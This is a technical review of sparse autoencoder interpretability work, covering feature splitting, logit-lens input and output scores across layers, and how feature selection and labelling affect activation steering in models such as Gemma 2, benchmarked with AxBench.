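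In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) measured this in the residual stream entering layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small. They compared ordinary SAEs, which they call local, with two kinds of end-to-end SAE. To train an end-to-end SAE, they replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, run the rest of the network, and penalise any change in the probabilities it assigns to the next token. The second kind also penalises changes in the activations at later layers, so that the network computes its prediction in much the same way as before.

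At layer 6, the average similarity was 0.166 higher in the local SAE than in the purely end-to-end one, and 0.04 higher than in the version with the extra term. The three SAEs raised the model's loss by similar amounts. The order was the same in almost all the runs at layers 2 and 10. By this measure, local training produces more feature splitting at all three layers.

Individual features also show more splitting in the local SAE. At layer 6, it has separate features for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "posted by" and "killed by", while the SAE with the extra term has features that activate on "by" in a wide range of contexts. One cluster of features, which promote sentence openers such as "Moreover" and "However", contains 67 features from the local SAE and three from the other. The 67 seem to differ mainly in the kind of text they respond to. But the local SAE has far fewer features than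 the other for the token that separates documents.

Many of these fine distinctions seem to matter little for prediction. The local SAEs needed more than twice as many active features per token as the end-to-end ones to preserve the model's predictions equally well. If the difference between "led by" and "posted by" has little effect on later layers, steering with one narrow feature instead of a general one may require more strength but otherwise do little harm. However, Braun and colleagues tested predictions on ordinary text, and a steering vector can push activations well outside their usual range.

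Low similarity doesn't guarantee better features either. Braun and colleagues trained two purely end-to-end SAEs from different random starting points and got dictionaries with quite different features. The local SAEs and those with the extra term were much more consistent across starting points.

Their measurements don't settle whether splitting changes with depth, because the SAEs at the three layers differ in other ways. These are the local SAEs that they matched with end-to-end ones at each layer:

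| Layer | L0 | Live features | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 |
| 6 | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.144 |
| 10 | 162.7 | 33,000 | 0.122 |

The SAE at layer 10 has more than twice as many active features per token (L0) as the one at layer 6. When Braun and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty at a fixed layer, runs with fewer live features had higher average similarity. Their appendix describes this as less splitting, which reverses their own reading of the measure. We would expect fewer live features to go with higher similarity from the law example if the stronger penalty left fewer features alive, because a stronger penalty also makes narrow combinations more worthwhile. A difference in similarity between layers 6 and 10 could therefore come from the difference in L0 alone.

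He, Shu and colleagues compared SAE dictionaries of different sizes, but only at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. They started from a feature for historical events that harmed humanity and took its six nearest neighbours in each of two smaller SAEs and the 24 nearest in a larger one. All 36 features concerned wars, pandemics, disasters and similar events, with smaller groups for subjects such as climate change and financial crises. The least similar pair had a cosine similarity of 0.28, whereas no two of 131,072 random directions (the number of features in the larger dictionary) had one above about 0.10. The larger dictionary covers this subject in more detail, but a single cluster at one layer can't show how the amount of detail changes with depth.

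A drop in average feature frequency does not show that features have split, even though narrow features activate less often. Features are rarer in the wider dictionaries of both Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. But if the number of active features per token is fixed, average frequency must fall as the dictionary grows, whether the extra features are split or new. With 50 active features per token, the average feature activates on 0.15 percent of tokens in a dictionary of 32,768 features and on 0.04 percent in one of 131,072.

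### One dictionary for every layer

Separate dictionaries make it hard to compare how finely two layers divide their concepts. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training a single SAE on the residual stream of all layers. They treated the activation at each layer as a separate training example, so every layer uses the same features. They did this for eight small models, including Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 small.

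Their results for Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, show how much the layers can share. Every SAE in this comparison has 32,768 features, with 32 active at a time. The numbers are the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

| Tested at layer | SAE trained at that layer | SAE trained at layer 0 | Shared SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.069 |
| 1 | 0.101 | 0.380 | 0.112 |
| 2 | 0.102 | 0.634 | 0.121 |
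| 3 | 0.091 | 0.660 | 0.104 |
| 4 | 0.136 | 0.676 | 0.137 |

The dictionary from layer 0 fails badly even at layer 1, but a dictionary of the same size shared across layers does almost as well at every layer as that layer's own SAE.

The shared SAE reuses features across layers instead of giving each layer its own block of features. Lawson and colleagues found that, over 10 million tokens, the variance in layer for a typical feature was 54 to 88 percent of the variance for all features together, depending on the model. On a single token, it was only about 1 to 10 percent of that feature's own total. The same feature may therefore be active at layer 3 on one token and at layer 9 on another, but it is seldom active at both on the same token. They also found few near-copies, meaning features with almost the same direction that are active at different layers.

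Because the layers share so many features, we can't count how many concepts belong to each layer. It is also unclear whether features become more layer-specific as the shared dictionary grows. The variance measure suggests that they spread over more layers, but entropy, another measure of spread, suggests the opposite.

Lawson and colleagues also found that the average similarity between neighbouring features rose with dictionary size and fell when more features were active per token. This is consistent with the account of splitting above and with the effect of sparsity in GPT-2 small. But a shared dictionary has one average for the whole model, so it can't show which layers have the most splitting.

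### Which widths exist at which layers

The most direct way to study splitting is to compare dictionaries of several sizes at one layer and then repeat the comparison at others. For Gemma 2, the choice of published SAEs limits this severely. The table lists the sizes available for the residual stream, with K standing for 1,024:

| Model | Every layer | Some layers only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16K, 64K | 32K, 128K, 256K and 512K at layer 12; about a million at layers 5, 12 and 19 |
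| Gemma 2 9B | 16K, 128K | 32K, 64K, 256K and 512K at layer 20; about a million at layers 9, 20 and 31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32K, 128K | none |
| Gemma 3, five model sizes | 16K, 256K | 64K and about a million at four layers of each model |

Lieberum and colleagues trained the full series of dictionary sizes, from 16K to 512K, to study feature splitting, but only at one middle layer of each model. The million-feature SAEs aren't part of this series because they used a different range of sparsity penalties. The 16K SAEs were trained on 4 billion tokens, the million-feature ones on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion, so part of any difference between a small and a large dictionary may come from the amount of training.

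Studies of dictionary size have concentrated on the layer where SAEs are available in many sizes. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) covers sizes from 16K to 512K, and *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) covers 4K to 64K, both at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The first tests how well a few features classify texts, which measures detection rather than steering. The second includes JumpReLU SAEs whose number of live features grows less than sixfold when the nominal size grows sixteenfold, so even at a single layer, the range of sizes can be narrower than the labels suggest.

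Gemma 3 has much better coverage. McDougall and colleagues released four SAE sizes at 25, 50, 65 and 85 percent of the way through each model, with matched L0 targets. But these SAEs may split concepts differently from the older ones because their training included a Matryoshka loss. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) explains that this method trains several nested dictionaries at once. Each dictionary includes the smaller ones and has to reconstruct the activation on its own. The smallest tends to learn broad concepts, and the features added in larger ones tend to learn more specific detail, so a general law feature is more likely to survive alongside the narrow ones. McDougall and colleagues list whether this resolves splitting as an open question.

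Using dictionaries of equal width would not guarantee a fair comparison across layers. Suppose one layer represents 10,000 concepts and another 40,000. A dictionary of 16,384 features has more than 6,000 spare features at the first layer, and the sparsity penalty favours using them for narrow combinations of concepts. At the second layer, a dictionary of the same size is too small and has to merge concepts or leave some out. Steering with single features could suffer at both layers, and a wider dictionary would make the problem worse at the first but better at the second.

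The Pythia-70M results are consistent with such a mismatch. With the same dictionary size and sparsity, the unexplained variance doubles between layer 0 and layer 4. Layer 4 may represent more concepts in total, in which case a wider dictionary would close the gap, or more concepts may be present on each token, in which case a higher L0 would.

In AxBench, Wu and colleagues used one dictionary size per model, so width could affect the change between layers only through this kind of mismatch. Splitting could account for part of DiffMean's lead at the earlier layers, wherever a description was broader than its feature, but it doesn't explain well why the lead shrinks. If concepts became more fragmented with depth, so that the shared component in the law example fell from 0.6 to 0.3, a narrow feature's cosine with $p$ would halve. The cosine for an average over 72 varied texts, the number Wu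 and colleagues used per concept, would drop only from 0.99 to 0.94, so DiffMean's lead would grow at the later layers. Less splitting with depth would narrow the lead by raising the SAE scores, but in AxBench those scores fell slightly.

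## What a feature does to the output at different depths

Steering might work better at some depths than at others even with a perfect dictionary at every layer, because features at different depths may have different roles. A feature near the input may record a word the model has just read, while a feature near the output may raise the probability of a word the model is about to write. Both can be accurate and easy to label, but steering requires features that affect the output. Arad and colleagues make this argument for Gemma 2. They think SAE features did badly in AxBench partly because Wu and colleagues steered with many features that have little effect on the output.

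### The logit lens

To test this, Arad and colleagues need a list of words for each feature. They get it from the logit lens, a technique for reading predictions out of the middle of a model. After the last layer, a transformer normalises the activation and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to score every token. The logit lens applies the same two steps to an activation $h$ from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between:

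$$\ell(h) = W_U^{\top}\,\mathrm{LN}(h).$$

When a decoder direction $d_i$ replaces $h$, the highest-scoring tokens are those the feature promotes most through the direct path from the residual stream to the unembedding. Arad and colleagues keep the top 20, written $L_i$ below. This list does not account for the direction's effects through later layers.

### Input and output scores

The input score measures how well this list matches the text that activates the feature. Arad and colleagues take between 20 and 100 sentences in which the feature is strongly active and note the token in each where it is most active. With $T_i$ for these tokens, the score is the share of them that are also on the list:

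$$S_{\mathrm{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T_i : t \in L_i\}|}{|T_i|}.$$

If 37 of 45 sentences peak on a listed token, the input score is 0.82.

The output score measures whether steering with the feature makes the listed tokens more likely. The model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", while the operator raises the feature's activation by ten times the largest feature activation at that point. Of the 20 listed tokens, Arad and colleagues take the one that now ranks highest among the model's predictions, with rank $r$ and probability $p$, and compute

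$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\mathrm{out}} = P_{\mathrm{steered}} - P_{\mathrm{unsteered}},$$

where $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

The rank hardly affects the output score, because Gemma 2 has about 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary and even a token ranked 1,000th has a weight of 0.996. The score is therefore almost exactly the rise in probability of a single token. A feature that raised the probability of 200 tokens by 0.1 percentage points each would shift a fifth of the total probability but score only about 0.001.

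### "Primary" and "hair"

Arad and colleagues illustrate the difference by steering continuations of "She saw a" with each of two features. For feature 9508 at layer 8, the logit lens gives variants of "primary". The feature is also active on that word, so its input score is 0.82, but its output score is only 0.000005. With weak steering, the model writes an ordinary sentence about a woman in the distance. With medium steering, it writes about a teacher, and with strong steering it repeats "school" over and over.

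Feature 8827 at layer 22 has variants of "hair" on its list, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At the best steering strength, the model writes about a girl in the crowd with "her hair a mess". If the operator sets the strength too high, the model just repeats "hair".

Arad and colleagues note that steering with the "primary" feature makes the model continue as if "primary" had been the previous word, rather than write "primary" itself. Suppose one axis of the residual stream stands for "primary" and another for "school", and a later MLP adds twice the first coordinate to the second because "school" often follows "primary". Adding (3, 0) to the stream before that MLP gives (3, 6) after it. The logit lens lists "primary" for the feature's direction, but the model predicts "school".

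Arad and colleagues mark the medium push as having no steering effect, although a sentence about a teacher could well be a mild version of the same shift towards schooling. One sentence is not enough to tell, but their measure would miss such a shift because "teacher" and "school" are not among the top words on the feature's list.

Features with high input and output scores tend to behave like the "primary" feature. The top word on the list for feature 6820 at layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B is "contact", and steering with the feature fills the text with "lenses". The top word for feature 448 at layer 20 is "missions", and steering with it produces "statement". "Lenses" and "statement" also appear lower on their features' lists, which is why the output scores are high. Arad and colleagues checked the pattern with pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words occur together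 than chance would predict. Features with an input score of at least 0.1 tended to generate words that commonly accompany their top word, whatever their output score.

### How the scores change with depth

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer's 16K SAE, 2,600 in Gemma 2 2B and 4,200 in Gemma 2 9B. Both models gave the same profile:

| Depth | Input scores | Output scores |
|---|---|---|
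| First half | High | Near zero |
| Between a half and two thirds | Low | Low |
| Last third | Near zero | High |

In the 9B model, AxBench uses layer 20, at the end of the first half, and layer 31, well inside the last third. If a feature's output score determines how well it steers, SAE features should steer better at layer 31. They did in the unfiltered rerun, but not in AxBench itself.

The high input scores in the first half may be partly due to Gemma 2 using the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. The logit lens will therefore map an early direction that still resembles the embedding of "primary" to the token "primary", whether or not that direction has anything to do with prediction. Models with separate matrices might show lower input scores in their early layers.

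*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also looks at features from five layers of Gemma 2 2B and describes a similar change. In shallow layers, the logit lens tends to repeat the words that activate a feature. In deep layers, it comes closer to the real effect of steering. In the middle layers, neither the activating words nor the logit lens reliably predicts that effect.

The logit lens is less trustworthy at some depths. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it fails to give plausible predictions for some models, and that features may be represented differently from layer to layer. In the paper's example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gives nothing interpretable for a passage before layer 21. The tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer, recovers predictions from those earlier layers. A low output score in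 the middle of a network can therefore mean either that the feature has little effect or that the logit lens gave the wrong list of words.

### Stages of processing

Research that doesn't use SAEs has found a similar division of labour. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Removing or moving the first layer wrecked the predictions, while the middle layers tolerated both changes well. From this and further experiments, which also covered Microsoft's Phi models, they propose four overlapping stages:

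1. **Detokenization.** Early layers combine the pieces of a word or name into one unit. Attention here goes disproportionately to the few tokens just before the current one.
2. **Feature engineering.** The model builds up more abstract features from context. The logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction.
3. **Prediction ensembling.** From about the halfway point, many components together turn those features into candidates for the next token.
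4. **Residual sharpening.** The last layers remove features that are no longer needed and adjust the model's confidence.

Their evidence for the third stage comes from MLP neurons. They multiplied each neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix and called the neuron a prediction neuron if it strongly promoted a small set of tokens. These neurons appear around the middle of the network and are most common about 85 percent of the way through. In the final layers, suppression neurons, which lower the logits of a small set of tokens, outnumber prediction neurons.

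*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) supports the first stage. Across twelve models, detokenization happened mainly in the first 6 to 30 percent of the layers. A few attention heads in layer 1 carry a signal from the preceding token to the last piece of the word, and that layer's MLP combines the signal with that piece. A feature from these layers may represent part of a word the model is still assembling, which would make it a poor way to introduce a topic.

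The SAE profile matches these stages fairly well. Output scores rise somewhat after prediction neurons appear, which is expected if those neurons write the directions that late SAE features capture. But both methods depend on the unembedding matrix, so their agreement is not fully independent. Lad and colleagues also did not study any of the Gemma models, and they describe the boundaries between stages as fuzzy.

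### Filtering by output score

If features with low output scores steer badly, discarding them should improve average steering performance. Arad and colleagues tested this by steering the continuations of 50 short openings, such as "The legend goes that", for up to 20 tokens each. They counted how many tokens from the feature's list $L_i$ appeared in each text and called the average count "generation success". For each feature, they excluded strengths that produced more than three listed tokens per text, then chose the strength with the highest ratio of generation success to perplexity.

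Without a filter, generation success averaged 0.5 to 0.6 in the two models. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4. A threshold of 0.01 removed about 60 percent of the features and raised the average by about 0.4. Discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference.

Part of this gain comes from depth alone, since most features with high output scores are in late layers. When Arad and colleagues used only layers 16 to 25 of the 2B model and 24 to 41 of the 9B model, generation success was already about 0.8 without filtering. Filtering within those layers raised it to the same 1.1 to 1.4, so the output score also helps identify better features at similar depths.

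But this test is partly circular. The output score measures whether steering promotes a word from $L_i$, and generation success counts words from the same list. One of the 50 openings is also the prompt used to compute the score. A feature that makes "hair" very likely after one neutral prompt will usually make the model write "hair" after others too. Predicting this from a single forward pass is useful, but a feature that changes the topic or tone through words outside its list would fail both measures.

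AxBench is a fairer test because a judge model compares the text with a description of the concept. Arad and colleagues report these average scores for Gemma 2 9B:

| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The filter helps at both layers, and more at layer 20, though the scores there fall from 0.373 to 0.338 before rising to 0.546. Few features at that depth have high output scores, so the 0.546 score may come from a small number of concepts. Arad and colleagues don't report how many remain at each threshold.

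### How much of the improvement comes from the filter

Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement, comparing their filtered features with the scores Wu and colleagues published using a different set-up. Filtering alone multiplies the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. The change of set-up accounts for 29 percent of the total rise at layer 20 (from 0.191 to 0.546) and three quarters of it at layer 31 (from 0.140 to 0.470).

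They also say that the filtered features at layer 20 reach 90.7 percent of the best method's performance. That percentage is consistent with a comparison to LoRA, which scored 0.602 in AxBench. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the model's weights, rather than a steering vector. ReFT-r1 is the best of the methods that steer by adding a single direction to the activations, at 0.630. The filtered features reach 86.7 percent of its score and about half of prompting's 1.075.

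At layer 31, the filtered features scored 0.470, compared with 0.401 for ReFT-r1. But the unfiltered features already scored 0.387 under the new conditions, and nobody reran ReFT-r1 under those conditions.

All of these comparisons also average over different sets of concepts. Filtering removes a concept whenever its feature has a low output score, while the rival methods' averages cover all 500. If half of the concepts score 0.5 with any method and the other half score 0.1, the average is 0.3. A filter that keeps only the easier half raises it to 0.5 without improving any vector. The filter could well favor easier concepts here, since a concept tied to one common word is probably easier to work into an answer than an abstract one. A fair comparison would score DiffMean and ReFT-r1 only on the concepts that pass the filter.

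The filter also doesn't help an operator whose concept it rejects, unless the dictionary has another suitable feature. The rejected features may still be useful, though. If a tenth of the concepts at layer 20 passed the strictest filter, the rest must have averaged about 0.26 for the overall score to be 0.293. If a quarter passed, the rest averaged 0.21.

Liu, Li and colleagues tested the filter on the 500 AxBench concepts for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and found no gain. They ranked the features by output score and measured how the average steering score changed as they kept fewer of them. Their published percentages imply that, over the whole range, the filter did about 6 percent worse than no filter. The filter should work at this layer, which is 81 percent of the way through the model, because output scores are high there.

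Liu, Li and colleagues point out that their experiment differs from the original in its model, judge, instructions and rule for choosing the steering strength. They followed AxBench's rule, which picks the strength that the judge rates highest. On the same texts, the rule used by Arad and colleagues averaged 0.105, compared with 0.140 for AxBench's. The 2B result shows that the benefit of filtering doesn't necessarily carry over to a different setup, but given these differences it doesn't refute the 9B result. Jørgensen and Hansen likewise found that dropping the output score from their selection procedure made little difference.

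### Good steering where output scores are low

The bigger problem for the argument is that several behaviours are easiest to steer in the middle of the network, where output scores are low. *Towards LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering* found the best refusal steering at around layers 8 to 13 of Gemma 2 2B, and corrigibility steering worked best at layer 14. In Arad and colleagues' profile, output scores at those layers are near zero or low.

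Results in other models are mostly similar. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tested steering at every layer of four chat models, using averaged differences between paired prompts. The best layers were 11 to 13 in Llama 2, 12 to 16 in Llama 3.1 and 13 to 15 in Mistral, or 35 to 52 percent of the way through. In Qwen2.5, they were later, at 63 to 70 percent. The best layer depended less on the behaviour than on the model. In Llama 2, it was layer 11 for survival instinct, 12 for sycophancy and 13 for the other five behaviours. Lad and colleagues also cite steering and patching experiments on sentiment, truth and the execution of simple functions that all worked best in the feature-engineering stage.

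Most of these results use averaged vectors, so they might not apply to SAE features. But in the refusal experiment, combinations of SAE features also worked best at those depths. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas trained sparse features of attention queries at an early, a middle and a late layer. Steering was most reliable at the middle layer on both of their tasks, which were planning a path through a grid in Qwen3-4B (layers 5, 17 and 25) and changing cognitive style in Phi-3-mini (layers 5, 15 and 28). Directions from a sparse dictionary can therefore work well in the middle of a network, at least in combination.

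The most likely explanation is that the output score detects only features that promote particular words. It can miss features such as refusal, because its neutral prompt, "In my experience," contains nothing to refuse. A direction that reliably makes the model decline harmful requests may therefore have no visible effect on the next word. The direction's effect depends on what later layers detect in the prompt, and the score doesn't capture this dependence. The keyword filter that Fang and colleagues used in their reasoning experiment has the same limitation.

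Features in early and middle layers do seem to have describable effects. Liu, Li and colleagues had an AI agent amplify a feature in texts where it was already active, look at which tokens became more likely, and write a description of the change. They scored each description by the share of the total increase that fell on tokens matching it, minus a penalty for matching tokens that the feature suppressed. A perfect description scores 1. The table compares the agent with Token Change, an earlier method that describes the affected tokens without this repeated revision:

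| Layer of Gemma 2 2B | Agent | Token Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| 12 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| 18 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| 24 | 0.73 | 0.46 |

The Token Change scores rise with depth, much like the output scores of Arad and colleagues. The agent's scores rise far less, which suggests that early features do affect the output, but in ways that are harder to describe. These figures are generous, because the agent could revise each description up to ten times after seeing its score, and each is an average over only 20 features. A feature can also have a consistent effect on the next token that is too weak to steer a whole answer.

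A feature's effect on the output also often differs from what activates it. Among 215 features with good descriptions of both, the two matched in 29 percent, were different but related in 64 percent, and had no clear connection in 7 percent. One feature at layer 12 is active on tourism, and amplifying it promotes destinations such as Malibu, Kauai and Puglia. That might still suit an operator who wanted text about tourism, even if the word "tourism" never appeared.

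A selection rule that does not rely on a list of words should therefore find useful features that the output score misses. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) proposes such a rule, which measures how much amplifying a feature changes the model's prediction of the next token, regardless of which words become more or less likely. Across three models, the rule improved steering by 52.52 percent compared with selection by output score.

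Later layers may also cancel a push before it reaches the output, which could be another reason for a middle-layer feature's low output score. In *Stories in Space* (2026), when a linear probe's weights were used to steer at a single layer, the effect disappeared within a few layers and the model's behaviour did not change. Steering at a range of layers carried the effect through to the output. But probe weights are poor steering vectors in AxBench as well, scoring about 0.1 at all four layers, while ReFT-r1 scores over 0.6 when steering at a single middle layer. Cancellation therefore seems to depend heavily on the direction of the push and can't be a general obstacle to steering at middle layers.

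Middle layers suit abstract behaviours, which may be because the later layers that turn features into words can express the added direction where it fits the sentence. A direction added at a late layer promotes the same words at every position, whether or not they fit. That may be enough for a concept that amounts to a word, such as hair, but probably not for refusal or sycophancy.

This could also explain part of DiffMean's decline at AxBench's later layers, though no one has tested it directly. An average over 72 varied texts may capture a topic well in the middle of the network. Late in the network, the activations depend more on the next word of each text, so the average may become a blend of many unrelated word predictions. That blend could still detect the concept, as DiffMean does, but steer badly.

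## How features are chosen and labelled

SAE steering can fail because the dictionary has no good direction for a concept, or because it has one that the operator overlooks or mislabels. To tell these apart, we can keep the dictionary fixed and change only how we choose or label its features. If steering scores rise, the dictionary already had better directions than the ones we were using.

### Where labels come from

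To label a feature, researchers usually run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages where the feature is most active, plus a few where it is weaker. A language model then writes a short phrase describing what the passages have in common. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open-source pipeline for doing this at scale, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. The passages show what the feature detects, but not how amplifying it affects the model's output.

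The text that activates a feature can be quite different from the text the feature promotes when amplified. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active mainly on text about competition in business and finance, but promotes words about war when amplified. The feature seems to help produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A label based only on the activating text would lead an operator to expect business writing from amplifying the feature.

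Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured how well labels describe the effects of steering. They amplified a feature at four strengths while the model continued three open-ended prompts, which gave 12 short texts. They made two similar sets by amplifying other features chosen at random. A judge model then picked which of the three sets matched the first feature's label. Random guessing would be correct a third of the time.

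For residual-stream features from all layers of Gemma 2 2B, the judge picked correctly 49.2 percent of the time with labels based on activating text and 56.5 percent with labels based on logit-lens tokens. If the judge guessed whenever it didn't recognise a feature's effect, it recognised the effects of about 24 percent of features with the first kind of label and 35 percent with the second. Labels based on activating text were better at predicting what activates a feature. Combining the two sources improved both these predictions and the judge's accuracy.

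Output-based labels don't require text that activates the feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used these labels to find inputs that activate some Gemma 2 features previously thought to be dead.

Standard tests of label quality check whether a label predicts the feature's activations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained SAEs with versions whose decoder directions or activation patterns stayed random or nearly random. The partly random versions scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained ones. A dictionary can therefore have convincing labels even if much of it was not learned in training. Paulo and colleagues proposed scoring labels by the effects of intervening on a feature, and found that this explains features that other scores miss.

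### Whether labels mislead more at later layers

Labelling errors would lower SAE scores more at later layers if three claims were true:

1. Labels based on activating text describe a feature's effect on the output poorly.
2. The mismatch is worse at later layers, where features mainly promote the next word.
3. A feature with the wrong label gets a lower steering score.

The experiment by Gur-Arieh and colleagues supports the claim that such labels describe output effects poorly. The claim about steering scores follows from AxBench's scoring, which gives zero to any answer that lacks the labelled concept, however much the feature changed it. Jørgensen and Hansen give an example from layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. When they steered with a feature they had matched to the label "equipment", an answer about eco-friendly holidays turned into advice about shoes, and the judge gave it 0 for the concept.

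The evidence that the mismatch grows with depth is mixed. Arad and colleagues found that in the last third of Gemma 2, the words that activate a feature rarely match the ones it promotes. The labelling pipeline in *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) is based on an assumption of a similar pattern, not a measurement of it. The pipeline gives the labelling model each feature's depth. For features that act on the output, it treats promoted tokens as better evidence than activating text, which is "often diffuse" for these features.

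The text that activates a late-layer feature may still indicate what steering with it does. If a feature activates just before the word "hair", most of the passages that activate it will contain "hair", so a labelling model that reads the whole passage can name the concept correctly. Labels can mislead at early layers too. For example, the layer-8 feature for "primary" has an accurate label by the usual standard, but steering with it produces text about schools.

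In AxBench, DiffMean's lead over SAE features is larger in the middle of the network than at later layers. Bad labels can help explain this difference only if they do more harm in the middle. If labels were more misleading at later layers, the pattern would be harder to explain, because better labels would raise SAE scores most where DiffMean's lead is already smallest, and SAE features would probably overtake DiffMean there.

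### Steering with a single feature

*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) shows how unreliable labels can be at layer 31 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, one of the AxBench layers. Xie aimed to make the model follow a formatting rule that the prompt did not mention.

To find features for a rule, Xie ran the same prompts with and without the rule and listed the features most active on the last token in each case. Many features were on both lists, including one for API requests and one for programming concepts. A top-$k$ vector, which combines the $k$ most active features, would include these irrelevant features. Xie removed the shared features and steered with a single one of the remaining features (top-1 selection). Xie compared this with steering using an averaged vector from the same two sets of prompts.

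| Rule | Averaged vector | Single SAE feature | Neuronpedia's label for the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON format | 97.6% | 43.9% | JSON |
| JSON format | 97.6% | 25.6% | JSON |
| JSON format | 97.6% | 0% | JSON |
| All lower case | 95.6% | 91.1% and 92.2% (two features) | Topics such as audio and punctuation |
| All capitals | 65.5% | 81.6% | Rules and conditions in user agreements |

An operator who trusted the labels could choose a JSON feature that never works. They would also have no reason to try the user-agreement feature, which beat both the averaged vector and an explicit instruction to use capitals (70.1 percent).

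Xie found no usable feature for a rule requiring particular words in the answer, because the ten most active features were almost the same with and without the rule. The dictionary may lack such a feature, or the search may have missed it because it covered only the last token.

On mathematics problems, the better method depended on the model. Xie steered the base versions of Gemma 2 2B at layer 20 and Gemma 2 9B at layer 31, and counted an answer as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, steering with the single feature raised the 2B model's accuracy from 5.8 to 18.9 percent, while the averaged vector raised it to 13.0 percent. For the 9B model, the averaged vector did better on GSM8K, reaching 58.7 percent compared with 52.2 percent for the single feature, but the single feature did better on three other sets of problems.

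In most of these cases, starting the answer with a single chosen word worked about as well as steering with either kind of vector. The 2B model scored 18.4 percent on GSM8K when its answer started with "Since", and the 9B model scored 58.2 percent with "First". Xie also reduced the steering strength sharply over the first eight or nine tokens, so the vectors probably acted mainly by changing how the answer began. The results are therefore weak evidence that either method finds a better direction for reasoning.

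Xie did not steer with several features at once, so the experiment can't show that one feature is better than a combination. In the work on neighbouring features, combinations of a hundred or more usually worked better than an averaged vector, but those tests used a middle layer and different tasks.

### Matching features to Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen tested whether better feature selection could improve the poor results of SAE steering in AxBench. They replaced automatic labels with tags that people had given their own posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to physics. The SAEs have about 131,000 features, of which an average of 10 or 11 are active per token.

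They treat each feature as a simple classifier. For every post, they calculate the share of tokens on which the feature is active, and predict that the post has a given tag if this share exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Comparing the predictions with the real tags gives the numbers of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN). The match between feature and tag is a calibrated F1 score:

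$$F_1^c = \max_\tau \frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}}{2\,\mathrm{TP} + w\,\mathrm{FP} + \mathrm{FN}}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag. The weight $w$ adjusts the feature's score to what it would be if that share were $\pi_0$, so that common and rare tags are comparable. Jørgensen and Hansen set $\pi_0$ to 0.001, which increases the penalty for false positives on any tag more common than that.

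Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", so that $w$ is about 10. One feature is active on 80 of the tagged posts and 40 others, and a second is active on 50 tagged posts and two others. The first feature has the higher ordinary F1 score, where $w = 1$ (0.73 against 0.66), but the second has the higher calibrated score (0.59 against 0.27). The method therefore favours features that are active on little besides the topic, even if they miss many relevant posts.

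Jørgensen and Hansen then drop tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, and keep the 50 best remaining feature-tag pairs. They steer with each feature on 20 AxBench instructions, using some to choose the steering strength and the rest to score the feature.

The method was developed on layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B with seven of the forums, and its settings were adjusted by hand to raise the concept ratings. Layer 17 and the other four forums were kept out of this tuning. Layer 17 is 43 percent of the way through the network and layer 32 is 79 percent, close to the two layers in AxBench. The layer-17 results are the fairer test because the settings were not chosen to suit that layer.

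For several forums, the average score was about the same as LoRA fine-tuning's scores at the AxBench layers (0.602 and 0.580), and three to four times the SAE scores in AxBench. Prompting still scored higher. Jørgensen and Hansen describe a general improvement and do not contrast the two layers.

Some steered answers include the feature's topic and still respond to the question. When asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model steered with a layer-17 feature for alcohol replied "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking. The scoring can be harsh. With a feature labelled as ornithology, the model described Walt Disney as "a rather plain, mousey-looking bird", and the judge gave the answer 0 for the concept.

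The change of set-up doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels, and the results were largely consistent with those in AxBench. This test used less sparse SAEs, but in their own method, neither the SAEs' sparsity nor the output-score filter made much difference. Output scores are mostly near zero at the depth of layer 17, so matching features to topics may find good ones that a stricter filter would reject.

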